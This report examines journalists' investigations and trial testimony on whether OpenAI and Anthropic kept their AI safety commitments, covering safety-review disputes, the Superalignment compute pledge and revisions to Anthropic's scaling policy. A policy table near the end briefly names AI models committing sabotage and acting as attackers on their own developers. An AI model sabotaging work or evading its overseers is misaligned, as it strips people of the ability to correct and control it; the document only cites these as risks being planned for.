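# Journalists' investigations of the gap between AI companies' safety claims and their conduct

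## Who investigated the AI companies' safety claims, and on what evidence?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American companies that build large AI models. Their leaders have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and both companies have made safety commitments, which are public promises to test, restrict or delay something, or to devote resources to it, for the sake of safety. Both also race to develop and release stronger AI to match or beat competitors. Since 2020, and especially since 2025, a handful of journalists have compared the warnings and promises with what the companies did. Most of their work concerns OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A smaller part concerns Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

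### What the companies said

The best-known warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. It ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war and calls for making it a global priority to reduce that risk, but it doesn't commit signatories to any particular action. Altman signed it, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Center verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

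OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. The wording gives OpenAI wide discretion, since OpenAI would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and the details would be left to "case-by-case agreements".

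The company later cited this clause as evidence of its good intentions. OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it among the features of the company's structure that align its incentives with a good outcome. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the mission but left out the clause, writing only that he expected periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts". The charter was still on the company's website in June 2026.

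OpenAI's mission statement has also changed. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traced the wording year by year and found that the 2024 version had shrunk to one sentence that did not mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported in *Fortune* that the word "safely" was gone and connected its removal with the company's restructuring into a for-profit. A nonprofit foundation still controls the business, but according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the for-profit's board.

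These promises helped OpenAI recruit. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for the *New Yorker*, explained in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the young nonprofit could not match Google's pay, so it offered researchers the chance to be the good guys. By Marantz's account, Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, turned down $6 million a year from Google. Researchers who gave up that much money because of a promise had a fair interest in whether the company kept it.

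Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues, and they set up Anthropic the next year. The founders have since described the split as a disagreement over how cautiously to build the technology and whether they could trust OpenAI's leadership to do it. Amodei kept notes on his time at OpenAI, which run to more than 200 pages according to Tech Brew, and the *New Yorker* later used them as evidence. Anthropic was therefore founded on a safety claim of its own, that a company under different leaders would behave differently, and reporters have tested that claim too.

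### Three kinds of gap

"They broke their promise" can describe several different failings. Take an invented company that pledges three months of outside testing for every new model.

- Broken commitment (the promise was still in force when the company failed to keep it): the company releases a model after three weeks of testing, with the pledge still on its website.
- Revised commitment (the company changed or withdrew the promise before it would have applied): a few days before the release, the company edits "three months" to "three weeks".
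- False assurance (an untrue statement that a safety step had been taken or was not required): the chief executive tells the board that outside testers have cleared the model, when nobody outside has seen it.

Revisions, breaches and false assurances each require different evidence. Dated copies of a company's web pages can often establish a revision, and sometimes a breach. Establishing a false assurance usually takes a witness who was in the room or a written record of what the speaker said, and even then the speaker may have been mistaken rather than lying. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause is hard to classify. It is hard to call the clause revised while it is still posted, and hard for outsiders to call it broken because OpenAI judges whether its conditions have been met.

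### The reporters and their sources

Karen Hao conducted the first sustained investigation, a profile of OpenAI published in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. Hao spent three days at the company's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees, collaborators and outside experts. The profile's central passage, reproduced in a forum thread titled *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, describes a mismatch between "what the company publicly espouses and how it operates behind closed doors". Hao wrote that fierce competitiveness and a growing need for money had eroded the founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Many of the insiders would speak only anonymously because they weren't authorised to talk or feared retaliation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions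 between business and public benefits* (2020) highlighted another detail, the charter's "quasi-religious" standing inside the company. The complaint in 2020 was more about secrecy and money than about skipped safety tests, which came up later.

Two books followed on the same day, 20 May 2025. Hao's *Empire of AI* combines a history of OpenAI with a broad critique of the industry, and includes reporting from Kenya, Chile and elsewhere. The Nation (2025) counted more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees among the interviewees, and Kris Yotam's wiki gives a total of around 260 people, plus correspondence and other documents. *The Optimist*, by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, is a biography of Altman. Descriptions of the book differ on the number of interviews, with W. W. Norton's British page giving more than 200 and Regina Public Library's catalogue entry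 more than 250. These figures count interviews, while Hao's count people, so they can't be used to rank the books.

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist in Brooklyn, writes the newsletter *Obsolete* and published a book of the same name at the end of September 2026. Lovely has covered OpenAI's restructuring at length, but the most relevant piece here is about Anthropic. Its headline, as Lovely lists it in *Original reporting*, accuses the company of "quietly backpedalling" on its safety commitments. Much of such a story depends on closely comparing a company's published policy with a release, and other people can repeat that comparison.

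Some of Lovely's funding has come from an investor in Anthropic. On the newsletter's page, Lovely discloses a past post as reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, and a grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Lovely also says there that the newsletter keeps complete editorial independence. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it and two foundations had bought shares in Anthropic out of the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* put Omidyar's investment at $1.5 million. An investor would presumably want Anthropic to look good, but Lovely's headline made it look bad, so this conflict does not seem to have shaped the story. The safety grant could create the opposite bias, since a fund worried about dangerous AI may well welcome articles about careless companies. Neither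 funder's interest is evidence that a particular claim is wrong.

Farrow and Marantz published their *New Yorker* article, about 16,000 words long, on 6 April 2026, after speaking to more than a hundred people. Farrow's summary, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, describes a year and a half of work, previously undisclosed internal memos, and more than 200 pages of documents relating to a close colleague of Altman's. The memos came from Sutskever and the long set of notes from Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) points out that both men now run competing companies, which gives them a motive to see Altman damaged. But they wrote the documents while still at OpenAI, which makes the documents better evidence than anything either man might say today. Farrow and Marantz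 told WNYC Studios that they had found no single smoking gun, only a pattern built up from many small episodes. Such a case can still hold if one or two episodes are discredited, but it depends more on the reporters' judgement about which ones to include.

| Investigation | Interviews | Documents | Named or unnamed sources | Access to Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao's profile (2020) | Nearly three dozen | OpenAI's charter | Many unnamed | Three days in OpenAI's office |
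| *Empire of AI* (2025) | About 260 people, over 90 of them from OpenAI | Correspondence and other documents | Both | No interview |
| *The Optimist* (2025) | More than 200 or 250 | No count published | Both | Interviewed |
| Lovely's newsletter and *Obsolete* (2025–26) | No count published | Company policies, legal disputes | Both | None stated |
| *New Yorker* (2026) | More than 100 people | Sutskever's memos, over 200 pages of Amodei's notes | Both | More than a dozen conversations, counting fact-checking |

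The sharpest contrast in the table is between the two books of May 2025, by Hagey and Hao. Mashable reported that in a post before publication, Altman said OpenAI had taken part in two of the forthcoming books about it. He named Hagey and another author, Ashlee Vance, but not Hao. Hao told Mashable that OpenAI had promised for months to cooperate and never did. At the end of NPR's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book Empire of AI* (2025), the presenter notes that Altman gave Hao no interview for the book and that OpenAI had not answered NPR's request for comment.

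Hagey had Altman's side of the story and Hao did not, but they reached much the same conclusions. Transformer's *Book Review*, which covered both books in May 2025, found that Hao's corroborates almost everything in Hagey's and often adds to it. The reviewer also thought Hagey was sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, a common problem when a writer has access to the subject. The agreement between the books is substantial evidence, but weaker than two fully independent confirmations would be, because few people saw the events of 2023 from inside and Hagey and Hao probably drew on some of the same ones.

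### The water-use error

The largest known mistake in any of these works is in *Empire of AI*, in a chapter on environmental harm from data centres. Hao's original text said that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a Chilean municipality of about 88,000 people, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population did in a year.

In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, the blogger Andy Masley (2025) challenged the number with simple arithmetic. According to Hao's endnotes, Google's filing with the Chilean authorities gave a draw of 169 litres of drinking water a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year, which is 1,045 times the 5,097,946 litres listed as the municipality's consumption in 2019. Masley divided the municipality's figure by its residents and by the days of the year, and got 0.2 litres per person per day, about a tenth of what an adult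 needs to drink to stay alive. He guessed that someone had mistaken cubic metres for litres, which would make the municipality's figure 1,000 times too small.

Masley was right. Hao and a Chilean collaborator checked the source and found that a government document had labelled its figures as litres when they were cubic metres. In a correction dated 17 December 2025, Hao (2025) took full responsibility and agreed with critics that a sense-check would have caught the problem. In the correct units, Cerrillos used 5,097,946,720 litres, and the ratio drops from 1,045 to 1.045. Hao now writes that the data centre could use more water than the entire population. The corrected consumption is about 159 litres per person per day, close to the Chilean average of 180 that Masley had cited.

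Masley thinks even this is too high, because 169 litres a second is the most the site could draw and data centres seldom use their full permit. Google's site at The Dalles in Oregon, which has a similar permit, used about a fifth of it. On that basis he put the Chilean site at around 0.22 times the municipality's use. Hao declined to adjust for this, arguing that researchers have not agreed on an adjustment for a site that does not yet exist, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, sought 48% more for three data centres in Aragon, Spain. "Could use" is defensible wording for an upper limit, but many readers will take it as a forecast. Masley's estimate is also rough. It relies on one site in another climate, and his post converts 3.8 million litres a day into 1.77 billion a year, when the correct figure is 1.39 billion.

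Hao corrected a second passage at the same time. The book had said that AI demand could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. In the underlying study, that range was the projected withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take in and return. The study projected that consumption, meaning water that evaporates, would be about a tenth of that amount. The next day, Masley added a note to his post commending Hao for engaging directly and fixing both errors.

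The error, which came from a mislabelled unit in a table of Chilean water data, shows that an implausible number could get past Hao and into print when it suited the chapter's argument, and stay there for almost seven months. Anyone using the book's other statistics, particularly those that rest on a single document, has good reason to redo the sums. The book's account of OpenAI's safety decisions relies on interviews with people who worked there and on their correspondence, and the error has no bearing on whether those people told the truth. Months before the error came to light, Transformer's reviewer had called the book's arguments scattershot and its reporting exemplary.

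The correction isn't evidence that the OpenAI chapters are accurate either. Masley could find the mistake because Hao had printed every step of the division. Readers can't check an unnamed executive's recollection of a meeting that way, so confidence in those passages has to come from other reporters who heard the same thing, internal documents, or testimony under oath.

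## What did reporters find at OpenAI, and did it hold up under oath?

In April and May 2026, several people in the reporters' accounts of OpenAI testified in a federal court in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued the company, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft for betraying the nonprofit mission, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) summarised the case. Musk owns a competing AI company, xAI, so he stood to gain from damage to OpenAI. But his witnesses, unlike a reporter's sources, were under oath and would have committed perjury by lying.

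### Safety reviews

OpenAI's new models were supposed to get approval before release from the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. According to a summary of Hagey's biography, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors.

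Hao gives a similar account of the same period in her May 2025 adaptation of *Empire of AI* for the *Atlantic*, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes at length. She describes Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" in the months before his firing. By then, the directors had discovered that he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the safety board's protocols, which was probably the Indian test.

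Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified at the trial that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated the model, NeuronFeed reported. Her testimony supports Hagey's account of the missed review, but the charge that Altman failed to tell the directors is separate. In *OpenAI #12*, a close reading of Hagey's reporting, the blogger thezvi goes further and writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the Indian test. Microsoft ran the test, and how badly Altman's silence reflects on him depends largely on when he learned of it.

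The best-supported episode concerns a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. By Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need to go through the safety board. The head of the department denied saying so. In a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026, a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she replied "No," according to TechYes (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel at the time, and found that his version and Altman's "were not the same thing". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* adds that she called the difference a "misalignment" between the two men, and that the *New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

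Murati's sworn testimony may add less than it seems to, because thezvi infers that she was a key source both for the directors in 2023 and for Hagey. If so, she was repeating her own story in the deposition. But she repeated it under threat of perjury, as Harrison Dupré (2026) stressed in *Under Threat of Perjury*, and Kwon's denial, as Hagey reports it, supports her.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. He put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, who said that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's facts were true, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) explained, and he had no firsthand knowledge of the release. Murati's evidence about what Altman told her supports the claim that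 he falsely said no review was needed, but it does not establish that the model was released without one.

Altman's assurances about the approval of the three enhancements and the legal exemption for GPT-4 Turbo were both false, but they were not necessarily lies. He could have misremembered which enhancements had passed or misunderstood Kwon, and the word "misalignment" leaves room for a misunderstanding. But both assurances made the safety process look more complete or less necessary than it was, which makes them harder to attribute to chance. The Indian test was a different kind of failure, because it broke a rule between two companies and Altman's fault was saying nothing about it. It was a broken commitment only if OpenAI had promised the public that every test would go through the safety board first.

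Altman replied in general terms when he testified on 12 May. He said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations and that there had been "misunderstandings", KVIA reported. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said.

The directors also objected to the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not told them about in advance. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Hagey had reported the same thing a year earlier.

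### The 20% computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI smarter than humans. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power researchers need to train and study large models. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in *Fortune*, reported that the team never received anything close to that share, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Murati was among those who made the decisions. By this account, the executive whose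 testimony did the most damage to Altman on safety reviews had also helped deny the safety team computing power. Murati, McGrew and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources supported him and said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence inside the company. One source disputed that cause, but not the shortage itself, and said the trouble had been there from the start.

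These sources, all anonymous, told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or shares they had already earned. They had some reason to, because OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back a former employee's vested shares if that person criticised it in public. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the provision, that he had not known about it and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that he would have it changed.

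According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team got only about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. That percentage isn't directly comparable with the pledge, which covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, because a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the total grows. But OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow tenfold for 2% of it to equal the pledged amount.

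On the available evidence, OpenAI broke this commitment, and it is the clearest broken commitment in the reporting on the company. A better defence is that OpenAI promised the 20% "over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or "1% or 2% for the first three years" with the bulk in the fourth. On that last reading, the *New Yorker*'s figure would have put OpenAI exactly on schedule. But OpenAI closed the team in its first year and reassigned its roughly 25 members, so there would have been no team to use the large final share. The company could still claim to be doing the promised work elsewhere until July 2027, but it would have to show how much computing power that work receives.

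Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's resignation with a joint statement. They thanked him and wrote of "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They promised "rigorous testing" and "careful consideration at every step", and emphasized testing the models under development more than theories about controlling future ones. The passages Kahn quoted from the statement did not address the missing computing power.

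The trial added little on this point. Campbell testified that OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization" during her years there, and that it told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her own team as well. She said it would be hard to achieve the mission without the kind of work her team did. Under cross-examination, she accepted that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power but said the mission did not necessarily need it. Her testimony is evidence of the change in priorities that Leike had described, but it does not show how OpenAI allocated its chips.

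### Shorter testing

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Eleven months earlier, Altman and Brockman had said rigorous testing of each new model was central to their approach to safety, so the report concerned the main safety promise OpenAI had left.

It is still hard to call the shorter tests a broken commitment, because "rigorous" does not specify a number of weeks. A company with more automated tests, or more people running them, can do in days some of what used to take months, and a test's length is only a rough guide to its quality. But a few days may be too short to find some dangerous abilities, which emerge only after testers have had time to try unusual approaches, and automation doesn't necessarily replace that work.

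The trial's best-known critics of Altman could not have settled how OpenAI tested its models in the spring of 2025, because they had all left by then. Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley left the board in November 2023, and Sutskever, Murati and Campbell had left the company by the end of 2024.

### The *New Yorker*'s other findings

Farrow and Marantz found another promise that was weaker than it looked. In his notes, Amodei described the charter's stop-and-assist clause as his chief safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Tech Brew reported that, as the deal closed, he discovered Microsoft could veto any merger under the clause. Microsoft, which had never signed up to the charter's ideals, could therefore block a merger even if OpenAI wanted it.

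In their interview with WNYC Studios, the two reporters also described a plan OpenAI's leaders had discussed in earlier years to offer AGI to competing governments, including China, Russia and the United States, and play them off against each other. Some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time, and the plan came to nothing. OpenAI broke no promise by discussing a reckless idea and dropping it, but the discussion was at odds with the caution it was promoting to recruit people.

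In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Altman publicly said that OpenAI stood with Anthropic on those limits. According to Marantz, he was privately negotiating for the same contract, which OpenAI then won. Whether Altman went back on his public statement depends on the terms of OpenAI's deal, since a company could take the work and still hold to the same limits.

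Altman said little to the reporters about current safety work, only that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When they asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, which aims to prevent human extinction, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." One confused representative's answer is thin evidence of what a large research staff does.

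### The firing of Altman

OpenAI's directors voted to remove Altman on 16 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within days. From his reading of Hagey, thezvi argues that the directors acted over ordinary misconduct by a chief executive. Many people believed that worried safety advocates had fired Altman to stop the company, a story that thezvi calls false and says Altman's allies spread. In the worst example of misconduct in Hagey's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written. McCauley had not said that.

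The sworn evidence mostly supports thezvi's account. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner said in video testimony there was "no one single cause" but a pattern relating to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and a toxic culture in which others had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

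Safety still mattered to the decision, because the nonprofit's directors were meant to restrain the business if it became dangerous, and they had to rely on Altman to tell them what it was doing. McCauley testified that the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". A director who was told that three enhancements had passed review, and then learned that only one had, would have good reason to question what they were told about the next model.

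Sutskever linked Altman's conduct to safety most directly. Hao reported that Sutskever thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and eroding any chance of sound decisions on AI safety, and that he told three directors that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". In court on 11 May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), the memo was 52 pages long, and thezvi notes that much of it relied on screenshots from Murati's work messages. Sutskever testified that behaviour like this was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among such goals.

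Sutskever now runs a rival company, but he told the court that he owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion. Testimony that hurt OpenAI could have cost him a lot of money, which makes it more believable.

Sutskever and Murati both helped to bring Altman back. Sutskever signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return, and testified that he did so to save the company from destruction. He did not take back the memo. Murati said that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive all along, even though he was "creating chaos" and "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She thought OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and repeated this at a conference in June 2026. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report on the conference, also gives Toner's less flattering account, that Murati was waiting to see which way the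 wind blew without realising that she was the wind.

Murati also testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and she told the GPT-4 Turbo story as an example of how he made a hard job harder. Her account of what Altman said is more credible because she had no safety cause to promote and so had less reason to exaggerate a safety lapse. But if the executive closest to the episode saw it as a management problem, the episode is weaker evidence that Altman was indifferent to the danger.

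The directors lost partly because they would not tell the staff, or even Murati, exactly why they had acted. thezvi thinks they were protecting her as their source. Sutskever confirmed that while Altman was out, they also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. After Altman returned, Toner and McCauley left, and Campbell testified that she worried their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". An outside investigation then examined the allegations behind the firing. According to the *New Yorker*, it never produced a written report, which is one reason so much still depended on the 2026 testimony.

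### The verdict

*OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reported that several of OpenAI's witnesses disputed that the company had given up its safety commitments. One of them, the company's "chief futurist", said that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's own commitment to safety. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's xAI. The comparison reflects badly on Musk, but OpenAI could handle safety better than xAI and still have broken its promises.

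Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the wider question of AI safety out of the courtroom. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4* reports that when Musk's side wanted a witness to discuss human extinction, she said, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI." The legal issue was whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

The case ended on 18 May 2026, when the jury found for OpenAI and Altman because Musk had sued too late. The court never ruled on the merits, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had misled anyone about a safety review. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal.

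## What did reporters find at Anthropic, and how did the company answer?

The reporting on Anthropic is mostly about its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company first published in September 2023 and had revised eight times by July 2026.

### How the policy works

Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Under the original design, a model that reached a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, needed stronger safeguards before release. The company groups the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2, the baseline, includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting its weights, the numbers it learns in training, from opportunistic theft. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to defend against sophisticated attackers without state backing.

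Anthropic says it uses more than 100 security controls to meet the ASL-3 standard. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights. The weights are such large files that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

The rules required Anthropic to move up a level if it couldn't show that a model was well short of the threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first of its models to get those protections. The company had not established that the model needed them, but it couldn't clearly rule out the risk. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* magazine that, by the company's modelling, someone might be able to use Opus 4 to synthesise something like COVID.

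Anthropic runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the rules. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable.

The company has admitted breaking small parts of the policy. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added danger minimal and extended the interval to six months.

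### The ASL-4 promise

Lovely's report, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, came out on the day Anthropic released Opus 4. Lovely argued that the company had released the model without doing something it had promised to do first. The main dates are these:

- 19 September 2023: In version 1.0, Anthropic defines ASL-2 and ASL-3 and says it will "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The definition is to include capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", and to be ready before the company trains an ASL-3 model.
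- 15 October 2024: Version 2.0 takes effect. Anthropic now treats the levels as sets of safeguards and, by its spokesperson's account, no longer has to define the next one in advance.
- 31 March 2025: In version 2.1, Anthropic promises instead to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moves up to a new set of safeguards.
- 14 May 2025: Version 2.2 takes effect, with no full definition of ASL-4.
- 22 May 2025: Anthropic releases Opus 4 under ASL-3.

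Anthropic's spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 text was "outdated" and rejected the suggestion that the company could change its promises at any time, saying that changes required board approval. After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted that but replied that the 2023 promise had also covered the warning-sign tests, and that those were missing.

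Both sides had a point, partly because the meaning of "ASL-4" had changed. The company had described abilities that would call for ASL-4 safeguards, but had not clearly described the safeguards themselves. It never did, according to a later analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

Lovely also had to qualify the word "quietly". The main version history on Anthropic's website didn't mention dropping the promise, but a comparison document linked from the same page did. The article now includes this clarification. One reader pointed out that the changelog at the end of version 2.1 also recorded the change. So the company had disclosed it, but in places where few people other than specialists would look.

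Readers argued over how serious this was. An Anthropic employee called the charge false, saying the company had tested Opus 4 against both ASL-4 thresholds before release. Another reader asked whether the 2023 policy was ever a binding promise, or only the company's best plan at the time. Lovely answered that Anthropic had chosen the word "commit". He conceded that the change was small, but the larger complaint was that a promise means little if the company can edit it.

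Anthropic revised this commitment, withdrawing the promise at least seven weeks before it released the model that would have tested it. The headline's "backpedalling" is fair, but the subheading's claim that Anthropic released the model "without meeting requirements it previously promised" could easily leave readers thinking the requirements were still in force.

A different edit, in version 2.2 of the policy, looks worse. It took effect eight days before the release and narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but a new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Lovely, after a reader pointed it out, thought it a bigger retreat than the one in the article. Skilled employees with legitimate access are among the hardest thieves to stop,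 and Anthropic took them off the list shortly before the standard first applied.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Lovely also reported on the Trust. In May 2024, *TIME* had reported, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. Six months after that date, Lovely found only four directors listed on Anthropic's website. The company had not answered a question about this when Lovely's article appeared.

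Knowing that the board had four members doesn't show how many the Trust had chosen, so this is weaker evidence than the dated policies. But the five-member board that *TIME* described did not yet exist, and Lovely found no sign that Anthropic had announced a new date. If the deadline was firm, the incomplete board comes closer to a broken commitment than the ASL-4 episode does. It also weakens Anthropic's main reply on ASL-4, because the company cited the board and the Trust as the check on its power to rewrite the policy.

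### The promise to hold back

In February 2026, *TIME* reported in an exclusive that Anthropic was dropping the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, does not contain this promise.

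Kaplan told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that binding itself alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of this situation, which the policy says "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

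Anthropic has replaced the single promise with two lists. One covers what it plans to do "regardless of what any other company does", and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't commit to alone.

| If AI can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
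| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that AI won't commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier |
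| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test alignment, and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that the company will grade itself on but that "are not hard commitments". Anthropic would match stronger safeguards at rival companies under some conditions. The firmest promises left are to keep the ASL-3 protections, publish the reports and maintain certain internal checks, such as an anonymous channel for staff to report suspected violations and a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures.

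How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old promise was. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the earlier versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened it to any case in which a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause therefore already depended on what competitors did from October 2024, but the condition was in a footnote and many people took the promise as binding. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

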